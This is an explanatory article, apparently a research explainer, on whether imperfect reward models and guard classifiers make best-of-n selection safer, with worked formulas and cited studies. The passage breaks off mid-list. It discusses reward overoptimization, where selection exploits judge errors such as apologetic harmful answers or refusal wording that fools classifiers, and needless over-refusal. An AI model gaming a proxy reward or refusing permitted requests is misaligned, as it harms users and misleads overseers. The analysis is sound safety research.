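# Whether imperfect reward models still improve safety when used to select among sampled responses

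## What is best-of-n selection, and in what ways is a reward model imperfect?

A large language model picks the words of an answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In best-of-*n* selection, the developer draws *n* answers to one prompt, scores each one with a second model, and shows the user only the answer with the highest score. The second model, called the judge, is usually a reward model, which is trained to score how good, or how safe, people would find an answer. The method doesn't change the model that writes the answers (the sampling model), so it works on almost any chatbot.

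A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten still complies the tenth time. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of response could select a refusal from several samples. But reward models learn from limited data, so they let some harmful answers through and sometimes rank a needless refusal above a useful reply. In practice, we need to know how accurate a reward model must be, and which mistakes matter most, for selection to leave users safer than a single unselected answer would.

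### One harmful request, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the developer has set *n* to 4. The sampling model writes four answers independently. The first declines in a sentence. The second declines and explains how people can recover their own accounts. The third apologises, then describes how to guess the password. The fourth gives full instructions for a phishing message.

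The reward model scores each answer to the prompt, say 1.9, 2.6, 0.4 and −1.3. The program returns the second answer, which scored highest, and discards the rest.

A judge that gives a lot of weight to apologetic openings would score the third answer highest, at 2.8, and the user would receive the password advice even though half the draws were harmless. Picking one of the four at random would have returned a harmless answer half the time. If the four draws are all harmful or all harmless, the judge can't affect whether the result is harmful, because selection can only return one of the draws.

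### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-*n* selection makes high-scoring answers more common, and for a given *n*, the change in an answer's probability depends only on its rank. If a share *u* of the sampling model's answers score no higher than a particular answer, best-of-*n* multiplies that answer's probability by *n·u*ⁿ⁻¹ (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*). With 16 draws, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about two thousand times less likely.

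Researchers sum up this shift as a KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of the sampling model. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the multiplier above. The average of log *u* for the best of *n* draws is −1/*n*, which gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If the same model generates one extra answer in addition to the *n* draws, then by symmetry each of the *n* + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer outscores the extra one with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

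| *n* | Chance of outscoring a fresh single answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.9 |

The middle column counts wins on the judge's own score, so it holds for any judge, even one that scores answers by how often they contain the letter *e*. It is therefore not evidence that the answers improve.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is an upper bound, which is nearly exact when every possible answer is unlikely but far too high when a few answers dominate. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large *n* grows. This could well matter for safety, because chatbots often decline in stock sentences,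 which makes some answers very likely. In addition, a judge that only passes or fails answers gives every passing answer the same score, so more draws add nothing once one has passed.

### Where the scores come from

To train a reward model, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. The usual starting point is an existing language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey, training then fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

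P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where *r* is the score. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, a gap of 2 to 88%.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. A reward model's zero therefore has no meaning, and a high score doesn't certify that an answer is safe. If four sampled answers are all harmful, best-of-n selection still returns one of them. Preference data for chatbots also commonly covers helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a single score has to represent both.

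A guard classifier is a model trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent family of these classifiers, trained on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. Qwen3Guard returns one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can run it in a strict mode, which counts controversial answers as unsafe, or a loose one, which counts them as safe. The boundary between safe and unsafe depends partly on the mix of examples in the training data. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier began to pass borderline cases that it had previously flagged.

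The remaining option, which needs no special training, is to give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions and use its verdict. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes instructions for a scale from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for a reply that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. On harmless prompts, the paper averages a reward model's score, which favours helpful answers, with a verdict from a prompted GPT-5-mini, which penalises refusals.

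### One judge, three uses

Selecting an answer at run time means paying for *n* answers to deliver one. To avoid that, developers can run the selection in advance over many prompts and fine-tune the sampling model on the winners, so that a single answer imitates best-of-*n*. Meta did a version of this for its Llama 2 models. Developers can also use reinforcement learning. Over many thousands of rounds, the model writes an answer, receives the reward model's score as a reward, and training shifts it slightly towards answers that score well. The standard objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the model from drifting too far.

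A judge that works well in one of these uses often doesn't work as well in the others, and there seem to be two main reasons.

Best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning differ in the range of answers the reward model has to score. When selection happens at run time, every candidate comes from the unaltered sampling model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-*n* as a search very close to that model, since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n* and reaches just 10 nats at 60,000 draws. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, each step started from the model that the last step had produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The model can therefore arrive at kinds of answer that were rare or absent when people labelled the pairs, and the reward model's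 accuracy on the old answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Fine-tuning on best-of-*n* winners lies somewhere between the two methods, because the reward model scores only familiar answers but its errors enter the model's weights, where they affect responses to prompts that the reward model never scored.

The other reason is that best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers that the language model is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair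 correctly, but by tiny margins, therefore always picks the best sampled answer in best-of-*n* but makes reinforcement learning very slow. The same reward model can also spread its scores widely over one language model's answers and hardly at all over another's. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models rests on a simplified language model with a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer, though experiments on real models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it.

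Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test in which a reward model must usually find the one right answer among four. They then let 113 reward models choose among 16 candidates on seven standard benchmarks, and test scores correlated at 0.87 with benchmark performance. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning instead, most of the decent ones gave about the same result. Performance dropped sharply, though, when the reward model and the sampling model started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, or when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts than the one used in reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that accuracy tracked the outcome more closely under best-of-*n* than under reinforcement learning. These findings are encouraging for selection at run time, but the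 benchmarks in *RewardBench 2* covered things like mathematics, code and factual questions, and none measured how a model handles harmful requests.

### Kinds of error

Random noise is the mildest kind of error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven prompted language models which answer was safer in each of 2,303 pairs, then asked again. Even with randomness nominally switched off, three of the judges changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their votes, while the others changed barely any. Noise makes selection less effective because some answers win by luck. In the simplest model Gao and colleagues consider, with normally distributed noise that varies as much as true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this error.

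It does nothing for systematic bias, where the score depends on some feature that has no bearing on safety or quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested for this by pairing an answer with a copy of itself that opened with an apology. The right verdict is a tie. Most of the judges leaned heavily towards the apologetic copy, one of them by a net margin of up to 98%. That figure overstates the practical damage, since near-identical answers leave a judge little else to go on. When the two answers came from different models, adding the apology moved the win rate by 15 percentage points at most, and merely swapping the order of the answers could move it by 29. (A judge that scores each answer alone avoids the order problem.)

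Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well be better, but bias persists. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, several at or near the top of the rankings, and found that length distorted the scores of all five. An older model favoured long-winded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, had overcorrected and could rank a short wrong answer to a maths problem above a long correct one. Prefacing a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. This last bias matters for safety because expressing uncertainty is sometimes the responsible thing to do.

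A false pass is a harmful answer that the judge accepts as safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran five guard classifiers on 282 harmful answers, and the classifiers missed between 24% and 35% of them, even though nobody was trying to deceive the classifiers. The training data may be part of the cause. One widely used set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so a classifier can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. Feng and colleagues found that adding such wording to harmful text flipped some verdicts.

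The opposite mistake is favouring needless caution. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning tends to make a guard model flag harmless inputs as harmful. Even a small bias can have large effects under selection, because more draws give the judge more chances to find a response it favours. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 16 independent draws is 56%, so a judge that always scores refusals highest would raise the refusal rate from 5% to 56%.

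### Why safety takes two measurements

A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. If an evaluation counts only harmful answers, a reward model that pushes a chatbot toward refusing everything will score very well. Evaluations therefore need to report both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate, which is how often the chatbot declines a harmless request or answers it with needless caution.

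*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) shows a tradeoff between protecting against harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. Of two existing training methods it compares, one refused few harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones, while the other protected well but refused many harmless requests. To account for both, the paper combines the rates of protection and needless refusal into a single score, which is useful for ranking methods but doesn't show which rate changed.

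Tests of reward models can miss the same problem. Each of the 450 safety items in *RewardBench 2* pairs one refusal, which is the correct answer, with three responses that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore get a perfect score on these items.

Counting refusals takes some judgment. The refusals in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) include answers that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user asked for, and answers that dwell on risks instead of addressing the request. A search for "I'm sorry" would miss both, so a model usually does the grading here too. It should be a different model from the one that made the selection, because the same model would repeat its mistakes and count them as successes.

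Four public test sets, all in wide use, supply most of the requests:

- HarmBench collects requests for harmful behaviour, such as help with cybercrime or chemical weapons, and comes with a classifier that decides whether the model complied.
- StrongREJECT pairs forbidden questions with a grader that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is, so that a model which agrees to help and then writes nonsense scores low.
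- XSTest contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, like a question about how to kill a Python process, along with genuinely unsafe counterparts.
- OR-Bench does a similar job on a much larger scale, with tens of thousands of machine-written prompts that seem harmful and aren't.

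## How accurate must a judge be before selection lowers the share of unsafe answers?

Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, and a judge selects one of *n* independently sampled answers. The judge can affect whether the selected answer is safe only when the sample includes both safe and unsafe answers. A perfect judge picks a safe answer whenever there is one, so it selects an unsafe answer only when all *n* are unsafe, which has probability *p*ⁿ. The worst possible judge picks an unsafe answer whenever there is one, so it selects one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Every other judge's probability of selecting an unsafe answer lies between these limits.

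With *p* = 0.1, two draws give limits of 0.01 and 0.19. With 16 draws, the lower limit is practically zero and the upper limit is about 0.82. Extra draws therefore widen the range of possible results but don't improve safety by themselves. Where the result falls in that range depends on the judge. Selection improves safety only if the result is below *p*, the share of unsafe answers a user would get without selection or with a judge that picks at random.

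### Two draws

With *n* = 2 there are only a few cases to add up. Both answers are unsafe with probability *p*², and then the user gets an unsafe one. If both are safe, the user gets a safe one. The remaining case, one of each, has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and here the judge picks the wrong answer with probability 1 − *a*, where *a* is its pairwise accuracy: the share of such mixed pairs that it ranks correctly. So

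unsafe rate = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

Subtracting this from *p* gives the improvement over a single answer, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1). If the model sometimes answers safely and sometimes doesn't, the first two factors are positive, so selecting between two draws lowers the unsafe rate exactly when *a* is above one half, regardless of *p*.

| Pairwise accuracy *a* | Unsafe rate when *p* = 0.1 | Compared with a single answer |
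|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.118 | 18% higher |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | no change |
| 0.7 | 0.064 | 36% lower |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 72% lower |

Beating the coin toss by a little gains only a little, though. When unsafe answers are rare, the proportion that selection removes is close to 2*a* − 1, so a judge that is right on 55% of pairs removes about a tenth of them. When unsafe answers are common, even a good judge has few mixed pairs to work with. At *p* = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.9 lowers the unsafe rate only to 0.828. (The same arithmetic works for needless refusals, with *p* as their share.)

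The derivation treats every answer as either safe or unsafe, so a careless remark counts the same as working instructions for a weapon. It counts a tie between a safe and an unsafe answer as half right, which is correct if the program breaks ties at random. It also assumes that *a* is the judge's accuracy on pairs that this model produces for this prompt, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Benchmarks usually measure accuracy on answers from other models, and Razin and colleagues warn that the figure may mislead when those answers differ substantially from this model's.

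There is some evidence that a judge's error rate can vary widely with the model being judged. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines programming problems where a short list of tests serves as the judge and a much longer list determines which programs are correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the short list ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models seem to make mistakes that are harder to catch. The problem looked milder with reward models. Most of 19 reward models scored a larger model's wrong answers to maths problems higher than a smaller model's, but they also scored its right answers higher, and a uniform rise in scores doesn't change which of one model's answers ranks first.

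### More than two draws

For larger *n*, pairwise accuracy no longer settles the matter, because the winner has to outscore all the other draws at once. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct. With "unsafe" in place of "correct" it reads

unsafe rate = *n* · *p* · E[*H*(*Y*)ⁿ⁻¹],

where *Y* is the score of a randomly chosen unsafe answer, *H*(*Y*) is the share of all the model's answers that score below it, and E stands for the average. Each of the *n* draws is unsafe with probability *p*, and it wins only if the other *n* − 1 all score lower.

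At *n* = 2 the exponent is 1, so only the average of *H*(*Y*) matters. *a* and *p* together fix that average, which gives the two-draw formula again. At *n* = 16 the exponent is 15. An unsafe answer that outscores half of all answers then beats the other 15 draws about three times in 100,000, while one that outscores 99% of them does so 86% of the time. Almost all the remaining risk therefore comes from unsafe answers near the top of the ranking. Pairwise accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, since a judge can rank most pairs correctly and still put a few harmful answers first. As *n* grows, the unsafe rate approaches the share of unsafe answers among the very highest scores.

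Two simple judges show that equal accuracy can produce very different results. Each judge only passes or fails answers, then chooses at random among those that pass, or among all the sampled answers if none passes. The lenient judge passes every safe answer and 40% of the unsafe ones. The strict judge passes no unsafe answers but fails 40% of the safe ones. If ties count as half right, both have a pairwise accuracy of exactly 0.8.

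| *n* | Unsafe rate, lenient judge | Unsafe rate, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 4.3% | below 0.001% |

With two draws the judges are equally good, as the formula implies. With more draws the lenient judge hardly improves, because about 4.3% of the answers that pass are unsafe and more draws don't change that share. The strict judge lets an unsafe answer through only when every draw fails, which soon becomes very unlikely.

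Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about computer programs that have to pass a set of tests. If the tests reject a good program, one can generate another, but more resampling doesn't make a program that has passed any less likely to be wrong. They conclude that a weak model with imperfect tests sometimes can't match a single attempt by a strong model, however many samples it draws. The guard classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested are closer to the lenient judge, since they passed many harmful answers. A developer who wants to use a large *n* should therefore care more about false passes than about overall accuracy.

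If a judge only passes or fails answers, better-than-chance accuracy is still enough to lower the share of unsafe answers at every *n* above one. Better than chance here means that safe answers pass more often than unsafe ones. The answers that pass are then safer as a group than the full sample, and drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes. *T1* (2025) proves a related result for a toy model in which half of all answers are correct. For any *n* of two or more, best-of-*n* returns a correct answer more often as a better-than-chance judge rejects more of the wrong ones. Better-than-chance accuracy is not always enough for judges that give graded scores, because their errors may be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

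### Prompts with no safe answer to pick

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the judge's errors and coverage, which is roughly whether the sampling model produces good answers. If every answer to a prompt is unsafe, then *p* = 1, both limits equal 1, and even a perfect judge cannot lower the share of unsafe answers.

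The average unsafe rate over prompts doesn't show how much selection can help. Suppose two chatbots each give unsafe answers to harmful requests 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of doing so on every request, while the second always complies with one request in ten and always refuses the rest. If a perfect judge selects from 16 sampled answers, the first chatbot's unsafe rate drops to practically zero, but the second's stays at 10%. A test that samples one answer per request gives both chatbots the same score.

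Real models seem to be between these extremes. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution to 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran the comparable experiment on harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 requests 20 times each, under different random seeds and at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one kind of label. For the rest, all 20 answers got the same label, so selecting among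 them could not have changed the outcome, at least at this coarse level of labelling.

Most of those uniform results were refusals, but some weren't. Gemma 3 12B refused in 78.5% of its answers, and its labels varied on 18.4% of the requests. Even if nearly every answer to those varying requests was a non-refusal, they couldn't account for all of the other 21.5% of answers, so at least 4% of the requests must have drawn no refusal in 20 attempts. A non-refusal isn't always dangerous. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, labels varied by far the most on requests for copyrighted text, and Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing such text is harmful at all. Labels varied least on requests about self-harm. If that pattern is general, selection can do the most on borderline requests, and less on the ones where a safety team would most want help.

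Sampling from several models might help with some prompts that one model never answers safely. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected one answer from each of seven open models to 6,000 prompts, about half of them labelled malicious. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so on only 18. This suggests that the models tend to fail on different prompts, though one answer per model can't show whether a model always fails on a prompt or was just unlucky.

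The other option is to return none of the sampled answers. An ordinary reward model can't support that decision because its zero has no meaning. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting the people who label the data reject every answer they are shown. In a reward model trained on those choices, a score above zero means the answer is acceptable for that prompt. They report that this method let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-*n*, though they tested it on film-review sentiment, not harmful requests.

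### Accuracy across prompts and within a prompt

Averaged over many prompts, the improvement from two draws is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1), where *p* and *a* vary by prompt. The improvement is zero on prompts that the model always answers safely or always answers unsafely, so the judge's accuracy matters only when it compares two answers to a prompt that the model sometimes answers safely and sometimes unsafely.

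A judge can score well on a pooled test even if it cannot tell safe from unsafe answers to the same prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless and never get an unsafe answer, while the other half are harmful and get one 20% of the time, so *p* averages 0.1. The judge ignores the answers and gives the same high score to every answer to a harmless prompt and the same low score to every answer to a harmful one. If we draw one safe and one unsafe answer at random from the whole pool, the unsafe answer always belongs to a harmful prompt. Five times in nine, the safe one belongs to a harmless prompt, so the judge ranks the pair correctly. The other four times, the scores tie. If ties count as half correct, the judge's pooled accuracy is 78%, and the two-draw formula predicts that the unsafe rate will halve from 10% to 5%. The rate actually stays at 10%, because two answers to the same prompt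 always get the same score.

Trained classifiers pick up a good deal of information from the prompt. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers to detect harmful answers, then tested them with and without the answers. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful answers and raises few false alarms. Four of the classifiers scored 0.53 to 0.54 from the prompt alone, against 0.65 to 0.70 with the answer included. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard, was nearly useless without the answer but scored highest with it. Information from the prompt is useful for filtering traffic but can't help choose between answers to the same prompt, so Llama Guard looks like the most promising selector of the five, although the paper didn't test selection.

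The gap between pooled and within-prompt accuracy can be small. Iyengar found that a language model judging attempts to fix software bugs scored a randomly chosen correct attempt above an incorrect one 79% of the time when the pair was drawn from all bugs, and 75% of the time when both attempts were for the same bug.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a much larger gap in ordinary chatbot conversations. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and the dataset included reference scores. Across all answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the answer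 that GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have given over random choice.

One reason is that differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's, and agreement about those differences doesn't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt. Another is that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of the pairs were ties. It ranked 67.6% of the untied pairs correctly, but its accuracy was 55.2% with ties counted as half right. A safety judge with that accuracy, choosing between two sampled answers, would lower an unsafe rate of 10% only to about 9.1%.

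I expect most safety judges to do better than that on clear cases, because a refusal and a set of instructions differ far more than two competent answers to an everyday question do.

Landesberg's own data support this. When the comparison included a deliberately unhelpful answer, GPT-5 ranked it correctly against the others 98% of the time. Adding those easy pairs raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but GPT-5's ability to separate the four original answers stayed the same. A safety benchmark that compares blunt refusals with full compliance could similarly overstate a judge's accuracy and hide its weakness on answers that are only partly harmful.

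The gain from selection also depends on the judge. Landesberg compared five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and each had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%.

Landesberg mainly recommends changing how developers audit a judge before using it for selection. They should measure the judge's correlation within prompts, how often it gives ties, how often it picks the best answer and how much of the possible gain it captures, using candidates as similar to each other as those in real use. In the main dataset, capturing half of the possible gain would take a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

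Landesberg also asked the judge to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%, although some easy pairs inflate both figures. In a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared every answer with every other, direct comparison captured less of the gain than separate scores did. It captured 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 69% against 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. A judge's result with two candidates is therefore a poor guide to its result with four, and developers need to run the audit with the *n* they plan to use.

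## Why can more samples make the selected answer worse?

Suppose 90% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe. Another 9% are unsafe, and the judge ranks them below every safe answer. The last 1% are also unsafe, but the judge ranks them above all the other answers. These might be replies that apologise at length and then give harmful instructions.

This judge's pairwise accuracy is 0.9, because nine in ten unsafe answers rank below the safe ones. Best-of-*n* returns an unsafe answer if at least one draw comes from the top 1%, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or if every draw comes from the bottom 9%, which has probability 0.09ⁿ. So

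unsafe rate = 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ.

Another hypothetical judge has the same accuracy but makes its errors lower in its ranking. It scores all the unsafe answers above the lowest-scoring tenth of the safe answers and below the rest. With n samples, the chance that the selected answer is unsafe is 0.19ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ.

| *n* | Unsafe rate, errors at the top | Unsafe rate, errors lower down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
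| 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 10.5% | below 0.001% |
| 100 | 63% | below 0.001% |

With two draws, both judges remove 72% of the unsafe answers, as the two-draw formula predicts. If the errors are at the top of the ranking, a third draw makes the selected answer slightly less safe, and with 11 or more draws the user would be safer with a single answer and no selection. Each extra draw is another chance to get one of the rare unsafe answers that the judge ranks highest, and the judge then selects it. With 69 draws, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the ranking half the time.

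The smaller the flawed region, the more samples it takes for the damage to show. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if quality runs from 0 to 1, a flaw confined to the top share δ of the ranking can change the average result with *n* samples by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is roughly *n*δ when *n* is small. A flaw in the top 0.01% of answers therefore hardly matters until *n* reaches the thousands, and a test at *n* = 16 would almost certainly miss it.

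### Measuring the rise and fall

Testing whether real reward models behave like this requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of selected answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments at OpenAI are the starting point for most later work, used a large reward model instead of human raters. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. The researchers treated its score, the gold score, as the true quality of an answer. They had the model mark the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy then selected among answers from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

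As *n* grew, the proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, while their gold score rose and then fell. The results fitted a simple formula:

R = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL.

R is the average gold score of the selected answers minus the sampling model's average gold score, and α and β are fitted to each proxy. The researchers chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000 draws. It still held, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

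The gain, α*d* − β*d*², has slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at *d* = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times the KL divergence. Between these two points, a developer would do better with fewer draws but still does better than with one. Selection is worse than a single draw only beyond α/β.

With invented coefficients of α = 0.9 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 0.81 when *d* = 1.8, or 3.24 nats, which takes about 68 draws. The gain is still 0.71 at 1,000 draws, and it takes over a million to fall to zero. With β doubled to 0.5, the gain peaks at about 0.4 after just 5 draws and falls to zero by 68. So the harm from extra samples can be a slow decline that few developers would ever reach or a serious problem at ordinary settings, depending on β.

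In the experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a lower β and reached higher gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since fitted a different law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

More training data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold but didn't need much less data to reach it, although the researchers say some of their unpublished findings contradict this.

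A larger sampling model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same as for the smaller model. In this comparison, the more capable model did not exploit the proxy's errors faster, contrary to what one might expect, though two model sizes are limited evidence.

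Under reinforcement learning against the same proxies, the gold score also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula, R = *d*(α − β log *d*). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same gain or the same loss, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods push on a reward model. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

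### One riddle, and a weakness of the experiment

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which is correct. With 100 draws, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

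The gold model is also a reward model with its own errors, and the experiment can only detect proxy errors that the gold model doesn't share. Both are versions of GPT-3, so they may well share some errors, in which case the measured fall in quality understates the real one. The prompts were general instructions, so the curves describe overall quality, not how often an answer is harmful.

### Random noise only shrinks the gain

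Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, one of which is much less serious than the rest.

Regressional Goodhart is the loss that comes from random noise in the proxy score, which lets some answers win by luck. If the score is true quality plus noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

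Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When the noise in a judge's scores has nine times the variance of true quality, nine-tenths of the selected answer's apparent gain is luck. Even so, drawing more answers keeps improving the selected one on average, however many are drawn. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations better in true quality than a random answer, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is 1.02 better. With a perfect judge, those gains would be 1.77 and 3.24.

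Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind therefore can't explain the fall in the gold score. They suspect the cause is errors that appear only at the extremes. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selecting from many samples will then turn up answers so long that this is no longer true. They interpret α as reflecting the ordinary noise and β as reflecting the errors at the extremes. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

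Noise that is independent of quality can't make the selected answer worse on average than a random one, whatever the noise's distribution. If an answer's noise and its competitors are held fixed, raising its true quality can't lower its chance of being selected. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the mathematics of selection, leaves a version of this result as an exercise for the reader. For safety, this means a judge can raise the unsafe rate above that of a single answer only if its errors are related to whether the answer is safe.

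### When very large errors are common

Independent noise can still eliminate a gain if huge errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Among values at least four standard deviations above its average, fewer than 1% are at least five above. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

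With normal noise, an extreme score most likely comes from a good answer combined with a lucky error, since a very good answer and a very large error are both very rare. With heavy-tailed noise, it usually comes from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary answer. As *n* grows, more of the selected answers are of that kind, and their average quality falls back to that of a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law, in which harder selection is useless, and distinguish it from the strong form, in which harder selection is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal determines which form occurs.

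Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions. They look at the answers whose proxy score exceeds some threshold and raise the threshold without limit, which is close to what best-of-*n* does when *n* is large. The error must be independent of true quality in both results:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, which is slightly stronger) and the upper tail of true quality is thinner by more than a linear factor, the average quality of the answers above the threshold returns to the overall average.
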